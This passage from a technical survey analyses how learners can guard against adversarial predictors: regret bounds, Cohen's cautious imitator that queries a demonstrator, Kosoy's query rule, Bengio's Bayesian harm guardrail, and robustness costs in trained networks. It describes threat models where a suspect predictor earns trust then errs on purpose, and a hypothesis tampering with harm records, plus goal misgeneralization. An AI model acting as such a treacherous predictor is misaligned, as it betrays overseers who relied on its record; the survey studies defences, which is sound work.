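The prior affects only the first term. With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 50, even if the trusted predictor has almost all the prior weight. Reducing that term to 1 requires a γ of 0.0002. The bound against a suspect predictor with a prior weight of 1 percent then exceeds 23,000 errors, which is more than the number of rounds.

An example in *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average*, by Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, shows that the problem is not just a loose bound. Two predictors take turns being right. Each scores half the available points, and so does a learner that always weights them equally. Hedge shifts weight toward whichever predictor was right last, just before that predictor is wrong, and falls behind the simple average by an amount that grows like √T. Giving the average a very large prior weight is not enough to keep Hedge's regret to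 it constant. Hedge would also have to learn so slowly that its regret to the original predictors could grow in proportion to T.

More elaborate methods can guarantee a regret of at most √(T·ln(1/w)) to a predictor with prior weight w. Koolen proves that this bound is achievable for two predictors but not optimal. With equal priors, it allows 83 extra errors against each predictor, while the optimum is 40. If the designer sets the bound against the trusted predictor at 0.85, the bound against the suspect one is 309, compared with 201 on the exact frontier. Koolen concludes that "simply putting a prior is not the definitive answer" for absolute loss.

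### Several suspect predictors

The exact frontier covers only two predictors. For more than two, Even-Dar and colleagues designed Phased Aggression, which runs an ordinary method such as Hedge but gives it only a small share of the learner's prediction. The trusted predictor gets the rest.

Suppose there are seven predictors and 10,000 rounds, so that Hedge's regret to the best of them is at most about 100. The learner starts by giving Hedge a share of 1 percent, so it can fall at most one error behind the trusted predictor. It moves to the next phase only when the trusted predictor is more than 200 errors behind the best one. By then Hedge is at least 100 errors ahead of the trusted predictor, and its 1 percent share has put the learner at least one error ahead. The learner then restarts Hedge with a share of 2 percent. This could set it back two errors, but its existing lead offsets one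 of them. The share keeps doubling until Hedge has full control, and the learner is never more than about one error behind the trusted predictor.

With this method, the learner can lose much more against the best predictor. It may fall about 200 errors behind in each of seven cautious phases and another 100 in the last, or about 1,500 in total. That is far above the 201 required with two predictors, but 1,500 is an upper bound for a general method, while 201 is an exact optimum.

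*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents a version that needs no advance estimate of Hedge's regret. It starts with a small allowance for that regret and raises the allowance when Hedge's actual regret exceeds it. It also learns faster when one predictor is consistently better. But its regret to the trusted predictor grows like the square of log T instead of staying constant. The researchers do not know whether the extra logarithmic factors are unavoidable.

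In a test on daily S&P 500 data from 2015 to 2024, each stock was a predictor and an index fund was the trusted one. Hedge fell substantially behind the fund, while the new method stayed close to it and had much lower regret to NVIDIA, the best single stock in hindsight. These results use returns converted to a bounded loss, so they do not translate directly into money.

### When the learner sees only the outcome of its own choice

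All these methods require the learner to see how every predictor would have done on every round. This is easy when the predictors forecast a public event, but harder when they recommend actions, because the learner may never find out what would have happened had it acted differently.

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proves that limited feedback makes protection far more expensive. If a learner chooses among K options over n rounds and guarantees a regret of at most B to one of them, its worst-case regret to some other option is at least of order nK/B. For two options and 10,000 rounds, the product of the two bounds must be at least about 10,000, ignoring constant factors:

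| Bound against the trusted option | Lowest possible bound against the other |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

A bound of 10,000 guarantees nothing, since the learner could do worse on every round. With full feedback, the corresponding figure was about 201.

The learner has to try the suspect option to find out whether it is better. Detecting an advantage of size g takes about 1/g² trials. If the option is actually worse by g, those trials lose about 1/g in total. A learner that may lose at most 10 in total therefore cannot test for advantages smaller than about 0.1. Missing an advantage of 0.1 on each of 10,000 rounds adds up to a regret of 1,000.

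Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, found an exception for trusted strategies that already choose at random and give every action a probability of at least s. The learner can observe all the actions while following such a strategy, so it can keep its regret to the trusted strategy below 1, while its regret to the best action grows like √T/s, apart from logarithmic factors. This suits a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the safest strategy picks each move a third of the time. It is less useful for a guard, because designers are unlikely to trust a strategy that regularly takes actions they consider dangerous.

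### Data of unknown quality

A learner may also doubt its evidence. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) study a learner that must judge which of two equally likely statements is true. It receives signals that point to the true statement with probability at least one half, but it does not know how reliable they are. Its regret is the squared difference between its belief and that of an informed learner who knows the signals' reliability. If it minimized its worst-case loss, it would assume that the signals were pure noise and ignore them.

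After one signal, the minimax-regret belief is 3/4, halfway between the 1 an informed learner would believe if the signal were perfectly reliable and the 1/2 it would believe if the signal were noise. The cautious learner's largest possible regret is therefore 1/16. The cautious learner can still be overconfident, as it would be if the signal were right 60 percent of the time and the informed belief were 0.6.

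With many signals, the cautious learner is almost always less confident than the informed one. If the signals have some fixed reliability above one half, both eventually find the truth, but their errors shrink at different rates:

- The informed learner's squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−Dn) after n signals, where D depends on their reliability.
- The cautious learner's falls like e^(−C√n), where C is about 3.2 times (2p − 1) and p is the probability that a signal is right.

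To reduce an error from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰, the informed learner therefore needs about twice as much data, and the cautious learner about four times as much. Che and colleagues call this gap the "price of robustness".

The learner's worst-case expected regret stays above zero however large the sample is, because an adversary who knows the number of signals can make them just reliable enough to be confusing. For 10,000 signals, the adversary makes them pure noise about 52 percent of the time and otherwise right with a probability of about 0.508.

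This rate does not apply directly to the sequence case, where the data are sound but the hypotheses are in doubt. But a learner that must allow that a good record may be worthless will similarly underuse genuine ones.

### Regret from a mistaken prior

Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, separate the regret that a learner expects from the regret caused by a mistaken prior. Their learner has a prior over future outcomes. On each round, it draws one possible future from that prior, adds it to the record so far and follows the predictor that would finish first. (The strategy of imagining coin tosses for the remaining rounds works in much the same way.) Its regret is

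regret = prior regret + excess regret.

Prior regret is the average regret the learner would have if its prior were right. Excess regret is the learner's actual regret minus its prior regret, and it can be negative if the outcomes are easier than the prior implied.

For N predictors and a suitable bell-curve prior, Terenin and Negrea prove that both terms are at most a constant times √(T·ln N), whatever the adversary does. No learner can achieve a better rate, so a completely mistaken prior can increase the worst-case regret only by a constant factor. The result depends on choosing a prior under which the future is hard to predict. A prior that made one predictor very likely to win would have low prior regret but could have a large excess.

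### How an adversary can use its lead

Like the other bounds on total loss, a bound of 0.85 extra errors relative to the trusted predictor does not prevent a disastrous error. Each error that the suspect predictor helps the learner avoid allows the learner to make another one later without exceeding the bound. Suppose u is 1 and the suspect predictor is right on the first 400 rounds on which the two predictors disagree. On those rounds, the trusted predictor has made 400 errors and the learner about 200, and the learner now gives the suspect predictor a weight of 98 percent. If the suspect predictor then errs on purpose, the learner will almost certainly err too, but it will still have made about 199 fewer errors than the trusted predictor.

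The same thing happens under log loss. A trusted predictor that falls 530 bits behind, as the overcautious learner in the background section does, has practically no weight left even if it began with half, so it cannot restrain the mixture during an attack.

*Low stakes alignment* compares the safety of a repeatedly retrained system to a regret bound, and relies on each decision having a small effect. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, similarly point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable.

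If the designer can recognise high-stakes rounds in advance, the learner can treat them separately. On a single round where the predictors disagree, giving the suspect predictor a weight of p risks p expected extra errors relative to the trusted predictor and 1 − p relative to the suspect one. If an error would lose a million units, keeping the expected extra loss relative to the trusted predictor below one unit requires p to be less than one in a million, so in practice the learner has to follow the trusted predictor.

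That can noticeably reduce accuracy, because the trusted predictor is weaker. Suppose it errs on 10 percent of rounds and the suspect predictor, if honest, would err on 3 percent. Over ten high-stakes rounds, following the trusted predictor adds an average of 0.7 serious errors if the suspect predictor is honest, and prevents an average of nine if it is adversarial and errs on all ten. Following the trusted predictor therefore lowers the expected number of serious errors if the chance that the suspect predictor is adversarial is above about 7 percent.

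## Asking for help when the leading hypotheses disagree

A learner that can't recognise dangerous rounds in advance may still notice when its leading hypotheses disagree. An adversarial hypothesis does harm only when it departs from the truth. If the learner gives substantial weight to both the adversarial and the true hypothesis, it sees them disagree before it acts and can query a trusted source instead. Cohen and colleagues designed the imitator described in the background section around this idea. The main drawback is the number of queries, and the known bounds on that number range from a few dozen to far more than the number of rounds.

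### How the imitator chooses an action

Each hypothesis gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next. On each round, the imitator goes through four steps:

1. It updates the posterior weights, using only the rounds on which the demonstrator acted, because its own actions are no evidence about the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the running total, meaning its own weight plus that of every hypothesis ranked above it.
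3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.
4. With the remaining probability, it queries the demonstrator, who then picks the action.

For a numerical example of a round, suppose it is day 11 of the three-hypothesis example, the machine is the demonstrator, the learner has watched it for ten days, and α is 0.05.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Share of running total | Probability of a 1 | Probability of a 0 |
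|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Turncoat | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Coin | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Coin's share is below 0.05, so the learner drops it. The lowest probability that either remaining hypothesis gives each symbol is 0.1, so the learner prints a 1 with probability 0.1, prints a 0 with probability 0.1, and queries the demonstrator with probability 0.8. If it queries and the demonstrator prints a 1, Turncoat's weight falls to 0.02 and the learner drops it too.

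With an α of 0.2, the learner would keep only Steady and would not query even on day 11. With an α of 0.01, it would also keep Coin. It would then query with probability 0.4 on an ordinary day, when Steady and Turncoat agree, because Coin assigns a probability of only 0.5 to a 1.

In the travel agency experiment, α was 10⁻¹⁴, which let in some very improbable models. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model gave a particular choice of restaurant features a probability of 0.222. The imitator used the lower probability of 0.111 from another model, which had only about one four-millionth of the leader's weight.

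### What the theorems guarantee

In the theorems, δ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis about the demonstrator. If q is the query probability on a given round and A is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of q³ over all rounds ≤ A × α⁻³ × (24/δ + 12).

A finite sum of cubes forces the query probability towards zero, but it doesn't limit the total number of queries. For example, a query probability of 1/√t on round t would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 200 queries in 10,000 rounds and 2,000 in a million.

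A second theorem gives the probability that the true hypothesis stays in the set on every round:

probability that the truth is always kept ≥ 1 − α/δ.

The truth can leave the set only if its posterior weight falls below α, so the inverse of that weight must rise above 1/α. The inverse starts at 1/δ and does not rise on average when the truth generates the data. By a standard inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most (1/δ)/(1/α), or α/δ. If α is a thousand times smaller than δ, the truth stays in the set with probability at least 99.9 percent.

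While the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. But the demonstrator can also pick the action during a query, so the action's total probability can be up to 1 + q times the demonstrator's. If Steady is the true hypothesis, the probability of a 0 on day 11 is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, compared with the demonstrator's 0.1. An action the demonstrator would never take still has a probability of zero.

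Over many rounds these factors multiply. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator. But if p is the event's probability under the demonstrator, the bound for the imitator shrinks only like 1/(log 1/p)³ as p falls. In the comments on Michael Cohen's 2021 forum post, Christiano asked whether the imitator could keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + c of the demonstrator's, for any small c, and guessed that this would take at least 1/c queries. Cohen thought it was possible but had not proved it. The closest bound had a constant factor of about 40 and also depended on δ.

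### Why the experiment needed so few queries

The travel agency learner had 17 possible actions and 3¹² (531,441) models. If the models started with equal weight, the first theorem limits the sum of cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Each probability is at most 1, so the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 even without the theorem. The theorem would not rule out any outcome until the run had lasted about 10⁵⁰ steps. The imitator made about 487 queries.

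The bound on unlikely events is just as loose. Over a run of that length, it can rule out an event only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below roughly e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The theorem about keeping the truth in the set is much more useful, since it limits the chance of failure to about 5 in a billion.

One reason for the gap is that the toy models are easy to tell apart. The hardest thing to learn is whether the demonstrator asks for a feature with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and each answer provides a third of a bit of evidence on average. A wrong value stays in the set until its weight falls below 10⁻¹⁴, which takes about 47 bits, or 140 answers. Three clients would need about 420 answers, not far below the observed 487. By this estimate, the number of queries grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/α, so an α of 10⁻²⁸ would only double it.

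The theorem must also cover every countable class of hypotheses, including classes in which each hypothesis departs from the truth at a different time. Cohen and colleagues found only a roundabout proof and do not know whether the factor of α⁻³ can be improved. Because α must be smaller than δ, the bound grows at least as fast as δ⁻⁴.

One suggested way to reduce the bound is to have the demonstrator act alone for a while, which raises the truth's weight before the imitator takes over. In the sequence case with α = δ/100, the bound is about 6 × 10³¹ at the start. It falls to about 3 × 10¹¹ once the data have refuted the ordinary hypotheses and the truth's weight is 1/9, but that is still too large to be useful for 10,000 rounds.

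### Christiano's hard case

Christiano described a situation in which any safe learner would need many queries. There are N equally weighted hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which the learner cannot identify in advance, all the wrong hypotheses would lead the learner to the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, only one hypothesis, a wrong one, rules out the right action.

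On each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and the learner cannot tell whether it is right. The learner therefore has to query on essentially every decision, so the number of queries grows like N, or 1/δ. With a δ of 2⁻²⁰, that would be about a million queries.

Cohen accepted the conclusion but called the situation "pretty preposterous" in practice. If the learner's first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the true one would have predicted something else. As long as observations keep eliminating a large fraction of the competitors, the number of queries grows only like log(1/δ).

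Cohen acknowledged that this phase might end, leaving only hypotheses that can predict well but err on purpose. The truth's posterior weight would then be about δ/ε rather than δ, and the number of queries would grow at most in proportion to ε/δ. Christiano replied that any useful theorem would have to include this step, and that the method would still be unworkable if ε/δ were 2¹⁰⁰.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about how the errors would be distributed over time. Cohen pointed out that one query is enough to stop a single hypothesis, even if it has n times the truth's weight. The number of queries therefore depends on how many separate rounds contain errors from adversarial hypotheses. Cohen saw no reason for these hypotheses to err in different rounds, while Christiano expected that enough of them would to exhaust any fixed budget of queries. The exchange did not settle the question.

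### Kosoy's query rule

Kosoy answered the hard case with a rule for a simpler setting, in which every hypothesis predicts a 0 or a 1 with certainty. The learner starts by discarding all hypotheses with a prior weight below δ. On each round, let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the unrefuted hypotheses that predict a 0 and a 1. The learner then

- answers 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0;
- answers 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0;
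- queries otherwise.

The adversarial hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε. If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, 0 would still have the majority without them, so they cannot have changed the answer. The learner can still err when ordinary hypotheses outweigh the truth, but Kosoy assumes that such errors are safe.

To bound the number of queries, let M be the total weight of the unrefuted hypotheses. The learner queries only when p₀ and p₁ are within ε of each other, so the smaller side weighs at least (M − ε)/2. Whatever the answer is, it refutes at least that much, and M − ε falls by half or more. After log₂(1/ε) queries, M is at most 2ε. Each remaining hypothesis weighs at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ of them are left, and every further query refutes at least one. Therefore

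number of queries ≤ log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ.

In the sequence case, this is 17 + 16 = 33 queries in 10,000 rounds. The next table shows how the bound changes with δ and ε/δ.

| δ | ε/δ | Most queries | Share of 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 8 | 33 | 0.3% |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 1,024 | 2,058 | 21% |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 8 | 1,013 | 10% |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | More than 10³⁰ | Possibly all |

Once the data have refuted the ordinary hypotheses in the sequence case, at most eight adversarial hypotheses remain, because each has weight at least δ. One query removes them all if they err together, but the learner makes eight queries if they err one at a time. Without a guard, the same hypotheses could cause one confident error or up to three marginal ones.

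The imitator has no such limit in the sequence case. It queries whenever any hypothesis in its set disagrees, even if that hypothesis is an ordinary one with a weight of 2⁻¹⁹ and all the others agree. There could be hundreds of thousands of such hypotheses, enough to cause a query on every round. Kosoy's rule ignores small minorities because the designer supplies a value for ε. In Christiano's hard case ε/δ is N − 1, so knowing ε doesn't help and both learners query on every decision.

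The rule therefore depends on a good estimate of ε. An estimate sixteen times too high would raise the bound in the sequence case from 33 to 269, while one that is too low could remove the protection. If the adversarial hypotheses weighed 8δ but the designer set ε at 2δ, those hypotheses could outweigh the truth by 7δ and make the learner give a wrong answer without querying.

Christiano agreed that the rule settles how many queries are needed for deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators who act partly at random, an adversarial hypothesis could err by shifting probabilities slightly, and Christiano expected the number of queries to grow like (ε/δ)², so a ratio of 8 would become a factor of 64. Nobody in the thread proved this, and Cohen warned that results of this kind don't always carry over, because the probabilities in an infinite series can shrink to zero and still have an infinite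 sum.

### Assumptions about the truth, α and waiting

All these guarantees require the true hypothesis to be in the class. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many settings, since no computational model will match a human demonstrator exactly. An adversarial model that gives the correct probability of 0.9 gradually gains weight over an honest one that gives 0.89. If the two start with equal weight and α is 10⁻¹⁴, the honest model drops out of the set after about 60,000 answers, and the adversarial model can then err without causing a query.

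The designer also has to set α below δ, which nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude below δ but have no general method for estimating δ. As an example of α being too large, suppose a million hypotheses have equal weight and α is 10⁻⁴. The set then holds only 10,000 of them, so the truth has a 1 percent chance of being included. If every false hypothesis errs on the same round, the learner will probably err too, without asking for help.

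Kosoy lists two further assumptions. The first is that a learner using only the non-adversarial hypotheses would be safe, but Kosoy later pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. The second is that asking for help never makes a safe situation unsafe, which Kosoy said "can and should be questioned". For example, a car that hands control to its driver during a skid may be in more danger than one that keeps steering. In the same thread, Christiano raised the possibility that many well-behaved systems could all stop and wait at once.

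The theorem about unlikely events requires the world to respond the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator acts. The simulated travel clients responded the same way to both, but real clients might react differently if they learned that a machine had chosen their restaurant.

Some learners ask for help without using a prior. Plaut and colleagues consider a learner whose payoff on each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that round, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe overall is the product of the payoffs. A risk of one in 10,000 on each round leaves only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, a learner either queries its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

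Their own algorithm avoids this dilemma by making two assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a class simple enough for ordinary online learning, and an action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The learner's total added risk and its rate of queries then approach zero as the number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for settings where actions permanently change later situations. These guarantees do not contain ε/δ, but they depend on a good measure of similarity. The second assumption would fail if an action were safe in one situation but dangerous in another that closely resembled it.

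### Cautious Bayesian predictors

The same set of leading hypotheses can be used to block dangerous actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority could outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as that member's. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/δ, the highest estimate within the set is at least the true probability of harm on every round.

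They tested this guard on a learner that chooses among ten options without knowing which of 1,024 reward patterns is true. A reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion, which ends the episode. Across 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, the results depended strongly on α:

- With α near 1, the guard rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.
- With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low.
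- With intermediate values, it performed much like a guard that used the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

None of the reward patterns was adversarial, so the experiment measured the guard's drawbacks but did not test its main advantage. It also showed why limiting the risk of each action is not enough. A guard that was given the true pattern and allowed up to a 10 percent risk per action still had many explosions, because taking a 10 percent risk 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

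Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. A simple theory that fits any amount of data may still classify harmless actions as harmful, and the guard could then block them indefinitely. But keeping such theories can be useful. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm. They agree as long as the recording system works, so with a small enough α both are likely to stay in the set. If the theory of actual harm classifies tampering with the records as harmful, the guard can reject the first attempt.

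*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies the cautious imitator to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward. Developers often limit how far such an agent can depart from a model of human behaviour. The usual measure of departure, KL divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the model's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. If a Bayesian model gives an unfamiliar action a probability of one in a million, an agent that is certain to take it adds only about 20 bits to the divergence.

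As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the cautious imitator gives each action a probability no higher than the demonstrator's. An agent that stays within a given divergence from the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the demonstrator, and it can't take an action the demonstrator would never take. But there may be no action that satisfies the limit, in which case the agent has to ask for help. The researchers expect the limit to hinder superhuman performance, and they know of no practical way to approximate the imitator.

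*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues for Bayesian prediction on the basis of similar caution. A predictor that keeps several interpretations of a safety rule can reject an action that only some of them classify as dangerous, whereas a predictor that commits to a single interpretation may pick the wrong one.

In 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, proposed a learner that asks for help when its expected future reward drops. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. A long run of good rewards makes the learner confident in familiar situations. In a new kind of situation, a loss of L again becomes plausible, the expected reward falls, and a mentor takes over if it reaches −1. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

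expected number of such handovers ≤ L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/δ),

where γ, which is less than 1, determines how heavily the learner weighs future rewards.

This bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but it can still be large. With a δ of 2⁻²⁰, a γ of 0.9 and an L of 1,000, it is about 139,000 handovers. The learner is guaranteed not to be the first to cause any event with a sufficiently short description, and L must double to cover each extra bit of description. This safety guarantee comes from the weight that a universal prior always gives to sudden changes, so it does not depend on ε/δ.

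The learner also hands control to mentors at random to learn from them. With the published schedule and a γ of 0.9, mentors would control nearly half of the first 10,000 steps and about 5 percent of the first billion. The learner's average performance eventually matches or exceeds the best mentor's. But Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the learner treats good and bad surprises alike, so it may never attempt something beneficial that its mentors cannot do. It is also impossible to compute exactly.

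The predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* can also withhold an answer. A guardrail estimates how much releasing the answer would increase the probability of harm compared with abstaining, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. This partly addresses the worry about waiting, because in an emergency where abstaining is also dangerous, the guardrail may allow an answer it would otherwise block.

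The guardrail, however, approximates the posterior average rather than the highest estimate among the leading hypotheses. Suppose that, in the sequence case, the true hypothesis gives an action a 90 percent chance of harm and the adversarial hypotheses, with 8/9 of the weight, give it none. The posterior average is then 10 percent, while the highest estimate is 90 percent. The paper's safety argument assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, and that assumption could fail if adversarial hypotheses had this much weight.

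## Measuring the accuracy cost in trained neural networks

In the explosion experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the learner had an explicit list of 1,024 hypotheses, so the researchers could calculate exactly what it should believe. A trained neural network has no such list, so to measure how much a guard reduces accuracy, a tester would train one network with the guard and one without it, then compare them on ordinary data. Comparing them on adversarial components planted by the tester would show how much protection the guard gives.

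Both networks should use the same total compute. This is easy to get wrong because many guards use extra compute to find hard cases. For example, Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2025), in *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification*, train a network to predict how unfamiliar machines will respond to inputs. At each step, their method draws a batch of tasks, measures the loss on each and learns only from those with the highest losses. If it keeps the worst tenth, it evaluates ten tasks for every one it learns from. An unguarded network could use that extra compute for more training.

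No published study seems to have planted adversarial hypotheses in a network's prior and measured both how well a defense protects against them and how much the defense reduces accuracy on ordinary tasks. The closest studies use networks whose prior the designer chooses.

### Networks trained on sampled tasks

An in-context learner is a network that learns a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. A prior-fitted network is an in-context learner trained entirely on artificial tasks drawn from a sampling program, which acts as the prior. Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently flexible network that minimises its average log loss over the sampled tasks makes the same predictions as the mixture. A designer can therefore contaminate or guard the prior by changing the sampling program.

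The closest test so far comes from Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026), in *RAD-TFM*. They started with TabPFN V2, a prior-fitted network that classifies rows of a table, and continued its training against an adversary that chooses which settings of the sampler to use. The adversary looks for settings where the network does much worse than the best of several conventional methods. It then changes the weight of each setting in proportion to

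old weight × e^(c × the network's shortfall),

where c depends on how far the designer lets the weights move. As with minimax regret, using the shortfall instead of the loss stops the adversary from simply choosing pure noise.

The results below are average AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The "realistic tasks" version had no adversary, but its sampler imitated real datasets from the same field.

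| Real datasets | Original network | Adversary only | Realistic tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMLB (91 datasets) | 0.9088 | 0.9109 | 0.9121 | 0.9119 |
| TabPertNet (70) | 0.8019 | 0.8113 | 0.8093 | 0.8185 |
| Engineering (20) | 0.9402 | 0.9386 | 0.9403 | 0.9422 |
| All six collections | 0.8780 | 0.8818 | 0.8819 | 0.8851 |

Across the six collections, adding the adversary lowered accuracy in only two of twelve comparisons, by 0.0016 on the engineering data and by 0.0002 on PMLB. Performance also varied less between datasets. On TabPertNet, the standard deviation of a rescaled AUC fell from 0.345 to 0.215 with both changes.

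These results don't rule out a loss of accuracy from the guard. The test datasets came from the real world and not from the original sampler, so the original prior was already somewhat wrong for them. A loss should appear on fresh tasks from that sampler, where an ideal unguarded network would have the lowest possible average log loss. The search also took a lot of computation, since one round fits seven conventional methods to 20 datasets for each of 100 candidate settings, or 14,000 models in all. The adversary could use only what the sampler could produce. On foreign-exchange data, which change over time, the method brought no improvement until the researchers added a sampler for such data.

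A simpler guard is to give the sampler heavier tails, so that the network sees more extreme tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers on linear regression with up to 64 examples per task. They drew the true coefficients either from a bell curve or from heavier-tailed distributions with the same variance. With unlimited training tasks, the bell curve gave the smallest errors on test tasks near its centre, while the heavier tails gave smaller errors on distant ones. With a limited number of training tasks, the heavier tails lost that advantage.

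An ideal network would lose very little from this guard. If the bell curve is the right prior for a task with one coefficient, switching to the heaviest-tailed alternative in the experiment (a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom) adds at most 0.15 bits to the expected total log loss, however many examples the network sees. The Student distribution also gives a coefficient ten standard deviations from the centre about e⁴¹ times as much prior density as the bell curve does. A trained network loses more because it has to learn the prior from a limited number of sampled tasks, few of which are extreme.

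*Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) tests contaminated observations instead of a contaminated prior, in a version of the estimation case with several observations. A network trained on clean simulations behaved like the exact posterior mean, so adding a single reading of 100 to 20 ordinary ones moved its estimate by about 4.5. The researchers then trained networks on simulations in which each observation had a 10 percent chance of coming from a heavy-tailed distribution. With the heaviest tails, the network learned to ignore extreme readings almost completely, and its response closely matched a classical formula, Tukey's biweight, with a cutoff of 6. On clean normal data, that formula needs about 102 observations to match the accuracy of the mean with 100. Like a cap on worst-case error, however, this training does not help when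 the contaminated data look normal.

### What an average can hide

A benchmark that averages over many tasks can miss large errors on a rare one. Li and Teng prove this for networks that only approximate the mixture. If a network's total log loss exceeds the mixture's by η bits, averaged over the prior, then its additional squared error, averaged the same way, is at most a constant times η. But in a world with prior weight w, the additional error can be as large as a constant times η/w.

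Their proof starts with a history that only one hypothesis predicts, and that hypothesis has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰. The proof then replaces the network's next 1,048 predictions after that history with coin tosses. The history is so improbable that this adds at most 0.001 bits to the average loss. But if the hypothesis is true, the network loses about one bit on each of those rounds.

A tester therefore can't infer from a good average score that a guard is harmless on rare tasks, or that an unguarded network is safe on them. Li and Teng show that the bound improves if no task is more than C times as common in testing as in training. The error then grows like log C + Cη. Sampling an important rare task more often in training reduces C but leaves fewer samples of everything else.

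### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The agent that behaves most like an adversarial hypothesis is one that does well in training while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top left corner in all but a small share of the training mazes, so a mouse that always went to the corner would earn almost as much reward as one that went to the cheese.

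With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go for the cheese only if about 10 percent of mazes were revealing. With the guard, an adversary that picked mazes where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible reward, 1 percent was enough. The strongest version of the guard, which could edit mazes and calculate the best possible reward exactly, worked in three different environments even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing. These results measure reward on revealing mazes, so they show how well the guard protects but not how much reward is lost on ordinary mazes.

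The guard can also reduce performance. In an environment with keys and chests, an adversary had to estimate the best possible reward from past attempts. It underestimated that reward on the revealing levels, and the agent did worse there than with ordinary training.

This is encouraging evidence that training for minimax regret can expose a wrong goal even when the learner has performed well so far. But the adversary must be able to create or find situations that reveal the goal. If a hypothesis errs only on a signal that the training simulator can't produce, the adversary will find no regret to penalize.

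### Perturbed images

Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy most extensively in adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to resist tiny changes to its input. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains why this training might reduce ordinary accuracy. In a version of its example with round numbers, each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that indicates the right answer 95 percent of the time, and 100 weak features that each average 0.3 in the right direction with noise of variance 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9 percent of the time, but an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 reverses that average and makes the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack. Protection therefore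 lowers ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points, and more data would not recover them.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training loss that lets designers adjust the trade-off. The loss adds the classifier's ordinary error to a multiple of how much its predictions change under attack. A larger multiplier gives more protection but usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

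*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinarily trained ones. The last column below includes only the classifiers for which Bunzel had the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model with exactly the same architecture.

| Images and largest change allowed | Classifiers | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Loss compared with the same architecture |
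|---|---|---|---|---|
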